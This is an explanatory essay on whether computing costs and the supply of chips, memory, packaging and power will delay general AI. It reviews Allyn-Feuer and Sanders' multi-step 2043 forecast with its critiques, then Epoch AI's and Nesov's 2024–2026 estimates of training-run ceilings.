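Even if someone pays to train a general AI, running it could cost more than hiring people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made the most detailed numerical case that this will remain true for two decades. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders had studied possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate and worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on how likely general AI was by 2043. They estimated 0.4 percent, while the judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent.

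### A demanding definition

The contest defined general AI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require that the systems be in large-scale use by 2043. They set the price limit at $25 an hour, which had to cover running the system, a share of its training and a robot body where the job needed one. The limit was generous, since about 90 percent of the world's workers earned less.

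This is a strict version of the human-cost threshold. A system that is as intelligent as a person, writes best-selling books and advises governments would not count if it took enormous computing power to run. The two authors thought such a system might well exist by 2043, and they considered general AI likely in the long run.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the path to cheap general AI into ten steps and estimates the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

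| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widely available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not cause a critical delay | 70% | 0.7% |
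| Early AI does not cause or advise one | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not cause one | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not cause one | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not cause one | 95% | 0.4% |

The hardware-bottleneck argument appears in the third and fifth rows, which cover the price of computing power and the supply of it.

### From a million dollars an hour to $25

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain, as Cotra and Carlsmith had, but put its computing power at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, about five orders of magnitude above the 1e15 FLOP/s that both had favoured. Three of the five orders came from the complexity of neurons. In the single-neuron study that Carlsmith had cited, imitating one neuron took about 1,000 artificial neurons. The other two came from timing. The lower estimates count operations when a neuron fires, about once a second, but a neuron can fire 100 times a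 second, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it also computes while silent.

The first adjustment is the more doubtful of the two. It may take many artificial neurons to imitate a biological one because the two kinds work differently. If so, it would also take many biological neurons to imitate an artificial one. Sanders later accepted this as a reason to lower the figure somewhat.

They estimated the price using the H100, which was then Nvidia's newest AI chip. They assumed that it did 1e15 useful FLOP/s and that a very large customer could rent it for $2.50 an hour. A system that needs 1e20 FLOP/s would use 100,000 of these chips and cost $250,000 an hour, and one that needs 1e21 would cost $2.5 million an hour. The cost would have to fall by four to five orders of magnitude to reach $25 an hour, and by more if the $25 must also cover training and robots. They used five as a round figure.

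Better chips could supply only part of that. Computing speed per dollar rose about 2.1-fold from the A100 of 2020 to the H100, or 27 percent a year. Fifteen more years at that rate would bring a 38-fold improvement. The authors reserved the last five years before 2043 for building enough of those chips.

They doubted that even this rate would last. The H100 system was 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, which they attributed to roughly 50 percent more transistors in the same area, a 40 percent higher clock speed and 50 percent more operations per transistor in each clock cycle. They expected the first two gains to shrink and had the most hope for the third, which depends on circuit design. Transistors per dollar had not improved between the two systems, though they cautioned that prices also reflect competition and discounts. They gave a 50 percent chance to a tenfold improvement in speed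 per dollar, 40 percent to a hundredfold improvement and 8 percent to anything greater. They saw a less than 1 percent chance that another technology would replace the transistor in time.

Electricity is another limit. A system that needs 1e21 FLOP/s would take a million H100s and draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Even if the chips were free, the electricity would cost about $100,000 an hour. A hundred million such systems would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

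Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore concluded that if cheap general AI does arrive by 2043, it will almost certainly be because it needs far less computation than they attributed to the brain. They were very unsure how much it would need. An AI can omit brain functions that its task doesn't require, such as smell, and it can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons. But engineers have rarely matched the efficiency of evolved systems, and first versions of a technology tend to be wasteful. They gave a 10 percent chance to each of ten ranges, from 1e16 FLOP/s or less up to 1e25 or more.

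The table shows the part of their calculation where the cost comes close to the limit. Each cell gives the hourly running cost and, in brackets, the chance of that combination.

| FLOP/s needed | Chips 10 times better | 100 times better | 1,000 times better | 10,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 or less | $2.50 (5%) | $0.25 (4%) | $0.03 (0.6%) | under $0.01 (0.2%) |
| 1e17 | $25 (5%) | $2.50 (4%) | $0.25 (0.6%) | $0.03 (0.2%) |
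| 1e18 | $250 (5%) | $25 (4%) | $2.50 (0.6%) | $0.25 (0.2%) |
| 1e19 | $2,500 (5%) | $250 (4%) | $25 (0.6%) | $2.50 (0.2%) |
| 1e20 | $25,000 (5%) | $2,500 (4%) | $250 (0.6%) | $25 (0.2%) |

The combinations that cost less than $25 add up to 15.6 percent, shown as 16 percent in the list of steps. Those that cost exactly $25 add another 9.8 percent. Leaving them out is reasonable because training and robots also have to fit under the limit. But with ranges this wide, the same assumptions could support any figure between 16 and 25 percent.

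The result depends far more on how much computation general AI needs than on how good the chips are. The chips of 2023 were already cheap enough if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, but if general AI needs 1e21 FLOP/s, it would cost $250 an hour even on chips 10,000 times better.

### Enough chips for a tenth of the world's work

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked what it would take for AI to do a tenth of the world's paid work, because a few cheap systems would not transform the economy. That work takes about a trillion hours a year and would require roughly 250 million systems, each busy half the time. For this step they assumed chips 100 times better than the H100, with 50 on a wafer. Running the systems would take about 300,000 wafers if each system needs 1e16 FLOP/s and 30 million if each needs 1e18.

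Training adds to this. They assumed that so much work across so many occupations would require the equivalent of a thousand training runs a year. That comes to between 20,000 and a billion wafers, depending on how much computation each run takes. They then considered seven levels of need, treated them as equally likely, and guessed the chance that industry could meet each.

| Wafers needed | One-gigawatt power plants needed | Chance of having enough of both |
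|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 1% |

The average is 46 percent. Making ten million wafers over five years would mean making 2 million a year, which the authors estimate is about as many as the world made on the most advanced processes in 2022. A billion wafers would require AI chip production to grow by 85 percent a year for fifteen years. A thousand large power plants would generate twice as much electricity as the United States does.

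The paper cites the chip shortage that began in 2020 as a reason for caution. The shortage cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021, though cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older types. Suppliers had a strong financial incentive to make more, but the shortage lasted about three years because chipmaking tools and factories take years to build. This is good evidence that supply responds slowly to a surprise, but weaker evidence about how it would respond to a rise in demand that chipmakers can see coming a decade ahead.

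### What the two hardware steps contribute

The two hardware steps have a combined probability of 7.4 percent, and the other eight have a combined probability of 5.4 percent. If cheap and sufficient computing power were certain, the forecast would therefore be 5.4 percent, still below the judges' lowest figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders devote more space to hardware than to anything else, but more than half of their pessimism comes from algorithms, training, robots and political or economic upheaval.

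The estimate includes a step for robots only because its definition of general AI covers physical work. A general AI that does only intellectual work doesn't need that step, and leaving it out raises the estimated probability to 0.7 percent.

The forecast also concerns delay, and it does not support the claim that hardware will keep general AI from ever working for a human wage. Using the same method, the authors put the chance of cheap general AI by 2100 at 41 percent. They gave a 75 percent chance that running costs would fall below $25 an hour by then, and a 99 percent chance that enough chips and power would be produced. In later discussion, Sanders guessed about 3 percent for 2053.

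The paper's figures are even weaker evidence against reaching the starting threshold. Running one system at 1e20 FLOP/s would have cost about $2.2 billion a year in 2023, which a large technology company could pay. Training is harder to judge because the paper's estimates ran from 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP, or about $700 billion to $70 quadrillion at 2023 prices. If chips improve 38-fold, the lower figure falls to about $18 billion, just under Carey's limit for a single company, but the higher one would still be many times the world's annual output.

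### Whether the steps can be multiplied

Several critics doubted that multiplying many probabilities together could give a sensible answer. Anyone can divide an event into many stages, assign each a moderate chance and get a result close to zero, even for events that go on to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated the objection and described an example of the mistake. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 percent by imagining six obstacles, each with even odds. But a candidate who has cleared five obstacles is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance of clearing the sixth is better than even.

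They replied that their estimates account for success at earlier steps. For instance, they expected fabs and power stations to go up much faster in a world close to general AI, and would otherwise have given that step a much lower chance. They also cited their 41 percent estimate for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a high number. But for 2100 they removed one step altogether and set most of the others at 90 percent or more. The test therefore shows only that high inputs give a high output, and it cannot show whether the inputs for 2043 were too low.

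A more specific objection is that many of the steps are sources of delay or cost rather than separate pass-or-fail conditions, so a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another. Suppose a project has three years to spare and faces three possible independent delays, each with a 50 percent chance of adding two years. The chance of avoiding all three is 12.5 percent, but the project can still finish on time with one delay, so its chance of success is 50 percent.

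Sanders answered that he and his co-author had estimated the chance of a delay long enough to matter. For war, they put the chance of a severe conflict at 40 percent and the chance that it would delay affordable general AI past the deadline at 75 percent, which gives a 30 percent risk. The second number is high because they expected affordable general AI, if it came in time, to come in the last five years before 2043. They advised readers who expected it sooner to lower these risk estimates. Removing all five risks raises the overall probability of affordable general AI by 2043 only to 1.1 percent.

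The two hardware steps overlap, which the authors' reply does not address. In the cost calculation, every successful combination costs $2.50 an hour or less. On the paper's assumptions about scale, a system at that price needs about 3 million wafers to do a tenth of the world's work, and a cheaper system needs fewer. So if the cost step succeeds, running the systems must take fewer than 10 million wafers. Four of the seven levels of wafer demand are 10 million or more, and only training could raise the total that high. At a billion wafers, training would add more than $1,000 to every hour of work, so that case would already fail the $25 limit. The production step, at 46 percent, is therefore partly a second test of price. If it covered only the chips for running the systems, the paper's odds would put it at roughly 70 percent and the product of all the steps at 0.6 percent.

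Critics also thought the brain estimate conflicted with experience. It implies about a million operations for each signal that crosses a synapse. If that were a fair guide to what an AI needs, matching human vision should take far more computation than anyone has ever used, but neural networks already do as well as people on a range of visual tests. Sanders said he did not believe an AI has to simulate neurons precisely, and that lowering the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. That could more than double the overall probability, to about 0.9 percent.

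These corrections are each modest, but they compound. With 36 percent for cost and 70 percent for supply, and without the robot requirement or the five risks of delay, the product is 6 percent, fifteen times the original figure. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the paper's 24 percent for algorithms and fast learning.

### Help from early AI

The largest disagreement was about what happens before AI becomes cheap. An expensive general AI, or a cheap system that does only part of what people do, could help design chips, robots and better algorithms. If either helped enough, most of the later steps would become likely together.

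Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this help to be gradual. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fed them, and computers have long helped to design better computers, but neither led to a sudden jump. Sanders added that a shortage of capable people does not hold research back. Millions who could work on AI don't, because nobody pays them to, and another worker at the same wage would not change that. If an AI company with 400 employees automated half of their work, it would produce as much as 800 employees, but its researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

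One critic replied that an AI that cost as much as a human worker would be worth several, since it could work day and night, copy itself and pass on what it had learned. Sanders accepted that this would have great economic value but doubted that a fourfold gain in labour would transform a field that depends as much on equipment as on people.

The paper's best argument is that if training a general AI takes 1e30 operations or more, that AI cannot help build the chips for its own training, because the chips must exist first. This holds for the first system but not for the millions of copies that would follow. By then an expensive general AI would already exist, and its owner would have a strong reason to use it to lower its running costs. Building a fab would still take years, and better chip designs would not shorten that time much.

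### Falling costs and the price of an hour

The cost step assumes that chips improve by 27 percent a year and treats the computation needed as an unknown with no trend. But the efficiency of methods has been tripling each year, on the Epoch AI figures that showed Cotra's forecast to be too slow. If running costs followed the same trend, the hourly cost of a system after t years would be

cost = starting cost ÷ (3 × 1.27)^t.

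A general AI that cost $1 million an hour would then fall below $25 in about eight years, so it would have to exist by early 2035 to meet the 2043 deadline. If methods only doubled in efficiency each year, the fall would take more than eleven years, and the system would have to exist by about 2031. Cutting the cost by five orders of magnitude is therefore less difficult than it appears from the record of chips alone.

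The calculation has two weak points. The tripling applies to the computation used to train models, and the cost of running them may not fall as fast. It also applies to results some model has already achieved. Developers can make a known ability cheaper by training a smaller model to reproduce it, but this does not help with an ability no model has yet. The trend can therefore help estimate how quickly a first general AI might become affordable, but it is little help in predicting when one will arrive or what it will cost at the start.

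Nor can anyone settle the question by looking up what developers charge per token. A model performs about one multiplication and one addition per token for each parameter it uses. With an invented 100 billion parameters and 50 tokens a second, that is 1e13 FLOP/s, which would cost less than 3 cents an hour at the chip price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Real costs are higher, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. But the bigger difference is between an hour of producing text and an hour's worth of work. The cost of work is closer to

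cost per completed task = (tokens used × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI attempts a job that takes a person an hour. Each attempt uses a million tokens, at $10 per million, and someone paid $40 an hour spends fifteen minutes checking it. If half the attempts succeed, each completed job costs $40, half of it for tokens. If the token price falls by 90 percent, the job still costs $22, because the checking still costs $20. If the developer also switches to a model that uses ten times as many tokens to reason before it answers, the token cost returns to its original level, and the switch is worthwhile only if more attempts succeed or checking takes less time.

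Token prices can also be above or below costs, since a developer may charge a high margin while computing power is scarce or sell at a loss to win customers. And they cover only the tasks for which people already use the models. A customer who pays $2 for a report that would have taken an analyst a day spends far less than the analyst would have cost, but the $25 limit applies to nearly all work, including jobs that no model can yet finish at any price.

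## How many chips and how much power can be supplied, 2024–2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the supply of chips and power as one uncertain step toward general AI by 2043. From 2024, other researchers tried to measure that supply. Carey, and later Lohn and Musser, had extended the trend in training computation until nobody could pay for it. The newer researchers started instead with the chips that factories can make, the power that utilities can deliver and the text that exists, and estimated the largest training run these would allow by a given year. This method can reveal shortages that money does not fix quickly, since a company with $100 billion cannot buy memory that nobody has made. But the limit it gives applies only to that year, because most of these supplies keep growing.

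### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) examined whether training computation could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Epoch AI conservatively estimated the supply for each of four constraints. It assumed that one company could get 10 to 40 percent of the available chips and power, and that a training run could last two to nine months. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total speed. An H100 costs about $30,000 and is close in both speed and price to the invented chip in the earlier examples.

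| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power at several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in communication | Nine months of training at most | 3e30 to 1e32 |

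Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, on hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation and twice the 1e29 FLOP of the earlier example, but only a fiftieth of Cotra's shortest-horizon anchor.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using 4e25 FLOP. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, for a total of 27 megawatts. A training run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Power would therefore need to rise only about 200-fold, to about 6 gigawatts.

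To find out whether anyone could get 6 gigawatts, Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90, and that uses other than AI would take 60 of the 90. If the best-supplied company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts.

A developer that could not get so much power in one place could train a model at several sites. Sites on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would take about 110 milliseconds to exchange an update. That allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a training run of 6e31 FLOP. The sites would need faster links than a single 2024 network switch provides, but Epoch AI expected the links to cost little compared with the chips.

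Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with its two scarcest inputs, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In the median projection, the largest training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP. If TSMC devoted all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below to AI, the limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

The data ceiling comes from two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, and a model makes the best use of a given amount of computation with about 20 tokens per parameter. Together they give

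training FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens².

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, which would support a training run of about 8e28 FLOP. Epoch AI thought images, video and audio might triple the supply. Models can also produce their own training data, though Epoch AI guessed that this would about double the computation needed for a run. This works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, errors in the generated data may make the next model worse.

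The amount of data needed also depends on the model's design. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The most efficient of these may need 240 tokens for each parameter in use. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens support only about 6e27 FLOP. Some developers reported training sets of up to 40 trillion tokens in 2025, and repeating such a set five times would be enough for about 1e27 FLOP, twice the computation used for Grok 4. A developer could still train a larger model on too little data, but would get less from each operation. A shortage of text therefore raises R, the computation a general AI needs, but does not change A, the computation anyone can attain.

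Of the limits on training, delays are the furthest off. A model has to finish one batch of training data before it starts the next, and it has to work through its layers in order. Each layer requires eight multiplications of large grids of numbers, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On the hardware Epoch AI considered, starting one multiplication and sharing its result within a server took about 14 microseconds, or about 110 microseconds for the whole layer, and adding chips does not shorten this time.

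At 120 microseconds per layer, a model with 850 layers takes a tenth of a second to process a batch, so it can process about 230 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is 1.4e16 tokens, the right amount for a model with 700 trillion parameters, and the training run uses 6e31 FLOP. Larger clusters also have delays between servers, which reduce the maximum size of the run.

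### Moving data between chips

Dettmers argued in 2020 that adding chips would soon stop helping because they would spend too much time communicating. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated when that would happen for a three-month training run.

The reasoning is partly geometrical. Multiplying two grids of numbers is like filling a box whose volume is the amount of arithmetic and whose faces are the numbers that have to be moved. Developers cut the box into blocks and give one to each chip. For a cube-shaped block with side s, a chip does s³ multiplications and moves about 3s² numbers. If a developer puts eight times as many chips on the same job, the sides of each block halve. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so it moves twice as much data per operation. Beyond some point, the chips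 are idle most of the time because data can't reach them fast enough.

Developers can keep the blocks large by making the whole job larger, with wider layers and bigger batches. But beyond a certain batch size, adding more examples hardly improves the update, and extra layers do not help because they have to run in sequence.

With specialised links between servers, which were already on sale in 2024, utilisation would start to fall at about 1e30 FLOP instead of about 1e28. At about 1e31 FLOP, delays make a three-month run impossible at any utilisation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought better connections could raise these limits at most a hundredfold, and that going further would require new training methods that allow much larger batches or models with fewer layers.

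Epoch AI's estimate of the most training compute that delays permit goes as high as 1e32 FLOP, partly because Epoch AI assumes a training run can last nine months. If the batch size is fixed, tripling the length of a run raises this limit about fivefold.

These calculations support Dettmers's claim that communication sets a limit, but that limit is far above current training runs. A run of 1e31 FLOP would be 20,000 times larger than the largest one known. The simplified model leaves out some data movement, so the real limits may be lower. It also assumes that developers keep training roughly the same kind of AI in the same way, and the limits may be higher if they don't. For example, a developer that uses much of its computation to generate training data can spread that work over many separate sites, because the chips doing it do not need to exchange updates at every step.

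The latency limit comes closest of all the constraints to a true cap, because it applies no matter how many chips exist. But it only limits a single training run of a given length, not how many finished systems people can run.

### A slowdown after 2028

The systems used for the largest training runs grew from about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 to 100,000 H100s in 2024, and Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026. That would be a 160-fold increase in computing speed in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. He attributed a factor of about 1.4 a year to better price-performance and the rest to bigger budgets.

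On that trend, the largest training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure barely plausible, and the second impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stopped growing, training systems would get faster only through the 1.4-fold annual improvement in price-performance. They would have become 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

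Nesov's limit on budgets looks less firm than it did in 2025, now that four companies plan capital spending of more than $700 billion in a single year. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon data centre Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of $35 billion, already above the $22 billion to $28 billion that Nesov expected for the leading system of 2026.

A commenter on the post suggested counting silicon instead of dollars:

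training FLOP = speed per unit of chip area × area of AI chips produced × share used in one run × training time.

The commenter expected speed per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year over the next three years, the area produced 1.65-fold and the share used in one run 1.5-fold. With training time unchanged, computation grows by the product of the three, about 3.3-fold a year. This agrees well with Nesov's trend, but the formula makes it clearer that growth has to slow, because the share used in one run cannot exceed 100 percent. If that share kept growing 1.5-fold a year, a run that used a tenth of the world's AI chips today would use all of them in less than six years. After that, growth would fall to 1.35 × 1.65, or about 2.2-fold a year.

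The growth in area is also partly temporary. The commenter estimated that AI chips were using only 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so production could grow quickly by using wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers. Once those wafers run out, production can grow only as fast as companies build fabs. For the longer run, the commenter guessed that area would grow 1.3-fold and speed 1.2-fold, or about 1.56-fold in all.

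So far, world supply has grown a little faster than the formula implied. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Concentration has increased more slowly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so the company's share rose by about a third. The share it used in a single run may have changed at a different rate.

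Other commenters questioned the 1.4-fold rate that remains after the slowdown. One pointed out that Nvidia's margin is large, so the same money could buy more chips if competition forced prices down. Nesov replied that removing the margin entirely would cut a system's cost by at most 60 percent, a one-time gain equivalent to less than three of the 22 years.

Another commenter thought the rate was too high. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so if spending on chips stopped growing, research would too, and chip improvement might fall almost to zero. The record in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* suggests that constant funding would only slow improvement.

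Nesov and the commenter who had proposed the formula eventually agreed on growth of about 1.55-fold a year, allowing for some continued increase in budgets. That rate brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Nesov did not particularly expect this future, which assumes no large AI breakthrough in the meantime, but he could not rule it out.

He forecasts that training runs will reach 5e28 FLOP in 2028. If they then grew 1.55-fold a year, they would reach 1e29 in 2030 and Cotra's 1e31 in about 2040. At 1.4-fold a year, they would reach 1e31 in about 2044. Better methods would bring these dates forward, although having less computing power for experiments would probably slow the search for such methods. If general AI requires 1e31 FLOP or less, such a slowdown delays the first one by a decade or so but does not prevent it.

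### Wafers and lithography

In 2024 Epoch AI did not expect the supply of wafers to limit production of AI chips. The 2 million H100s that Nvidia might ship that year would need only about 5 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 percent of the world's most advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI.

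AI's share seems to have risen quickly since then. ksinq (2026), citing research by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, reports that AI would take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures are second-hand, and they cover one process, while Epoch AI's 12 percent covers several. If they are right, AI companies could get only about a sixth more of these wafers after 2027 by outbidding all other buyers.

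They could also use older processes, which have more spare capacity but need more silicon and power for the same speed. Otherwise they have to wait for new fabs, which take three to five years. Epoch AI expected advanced wafer production to grow by 5 to 20 percent a year, or perhaps 27 percent if TSMC raised its capital spending by half every year. Combined with the formula's 1.35-fold yearly gain in speed per unit of area, this means computing power would still grow between 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold of recent years.

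Each new fab needs extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML, which makes roughly 65 a year. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. A large fab needs ten to twenty machines, so one year's output would equip three to six large fabs, although memory makers buy some of the machines. ASML cannot expand quickly because the suppliers of its mirrors and other precision parts would have to expand too.

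Even if ASML never increased its yearly output, the number of machines in use would rise every year, because fabs keep using the old ones. Wafer capacity would then grow by about the same amount each year. The percentage growth rate would fall over time, but capacity would keep rising until old machines wore out as fast as ASML made new ones.

Manufacturers can partly do without these machines by exposing each pattern several times with older ones. Chinese manufacturers have to do this, because export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of the country. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the xAI site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This comparison is at best a rough guide to the effect of lacking ASML's machines, because export controls also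 limit China's access to memory and finished chips.

### Packaging and memory

The first serious shortage of the AI boom was in packaging. Most leading AI chips rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Epoch AI dates the worst of the shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of this packaging capacity, so they could gain almost no more of it by outbidding other customers.

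TSMC responded by expanding its capacity, which was 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023. By the end of 2026 it should reach 120,000 to 140,000, according to estimates by the research firm TrendForce, cited in Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. That would mean capacity roughly doubled every year, at the top of the range that Epoch AI had forecast. TrendForce also expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by December.

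The December figure overstates the year's output because TSMC adds capacity month by month. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that Nvidia had secured about 650,000 wafers for 2026, roughly half the year's likely total, which left its rivals competing for the rest. Other packaging companies, including Amkor and ASE, have also expanded. The shortage delays individual buyers, but it is poor evidence for a lasting limit because companies can reduce it this much in two years.

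Memory supply is harder to expand. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Drives Surge in Semiconductor Forecast for 2026* reports that shortages of high-bandwidth memory, packaging and advanced manufacturing capacity should last until at least 2027.

Spending on AI chip components reflects the scarcity. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of the cost rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, while the processors' share stayed near 13 or 14 percent. These figures combine price and quantity, so they do not show how much more memory the makers shipped.

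The three companies can convert production lines from ordinary memory, and much of the growth in 2024 came from doing so. This makes memory scarcer for phones and computers, and once little ordinary production is left to convert, supply depends on new factories. In 2024 Epoch AI cited forecasts that supply would grow 45 to 60 percent a year, much less than the growth in AI computing capacity. If chips kept needing the same amount of memory per unit of speed, memory would limit the growth of computing power to about 1.5-fold a year. Nesov and the commenter reached a similar long-run rate by a different method.

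### Power and sites

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint to bind, but the optimists' best arguments were also about power. A gas power station costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt to build, depending on whether it captures its carbon dioxide. The H100s that a kilowatt can run cost about $17,000. Paying for all the power stations and fuel its chips needed would add only about 20 percent to a developer's hardware costs. Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40 percent by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more efficient. Companies can build gas and solar plants in less than two years, and the United States added about 250 gigawatts of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

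The grid is slower to expand, because new transmission lines take about ten years and a new power station waits about five years for permission to connect. Transformers can take two years to arrive. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that a company could find places to build a one-gigawatt data centre, but that a site for five gigawatts would be hard to find. He also warned that gas plants would need new pipelines. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a 2025 projection by Epoch AI in which the leading system of 2030 needs 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses.

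Those warnings are about how long it takes to get power, while the optimists' figures are about its cost, so both can be right. A company that can pay for electricity may still have to wait for a connection. Generating power on site shortens the wait but still requires fuel and equipment.

Developers have obtained power quickly so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts. The record was 237 megawatts in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record doubled about every ten months, although the doubling time is closer to thirteen months when calculated from only the first and latest records. At either rate, the largest site would pass 5 gigawatts, the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range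 for a single site, between late 2028 and the spring of 2029.

According to Epoch AI, computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, faster than its power has grown, because newer chips do more computation per watt. New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, the site could do about 2.4e27 FLOP in 100 days, five times the total used to train Grok 4.

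Two planned sites, Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater, should each have about 5 million H100-equivalents when finished, and Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be fully running by September 2027. A 100-day training run there would use about 1.7e28 FLOP, past the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to start falling. Training runs may therefore first test that limit in practice before the end of the decade.

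Construction has not been the main obstacle either, since a gigawatt site can be built in two years or less, according to Epoch AI (2025). A developer can also reserve its largest sites for training, because inference is easy to spread over many smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand splits about equally among training, experiments and inference.

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, concluded in a joint study that the largest training runs of 2030 would probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Even 16 gigawatts is little more than 3 percent of average US power generation in 2023. Supplying that much to one company by a particular year may be impossible, but there is no sign that the country could never generate it. Power limits how fast and where A can grow, but it gives no reason to expect a permanent ceiling near the present level.

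### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of computing power adds about a year to the wait between deciding to invest and having the chips running. Simple extrapolation suggested a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but accounting for these longer waits moves the date to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing on trend for a year or two longer than the total stock, because a developer can move chips from other work to training.

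Such delays affect the two thresholds very differently. In Epoch AI's median projection, the largest training run in 2030 would have 100 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of nearly 400 million. A 100-day run of 1e29 FLOP would need 29 million, or about 7 percent of that stock. A single buyer could plausibly obtain that many, even during a shortage.

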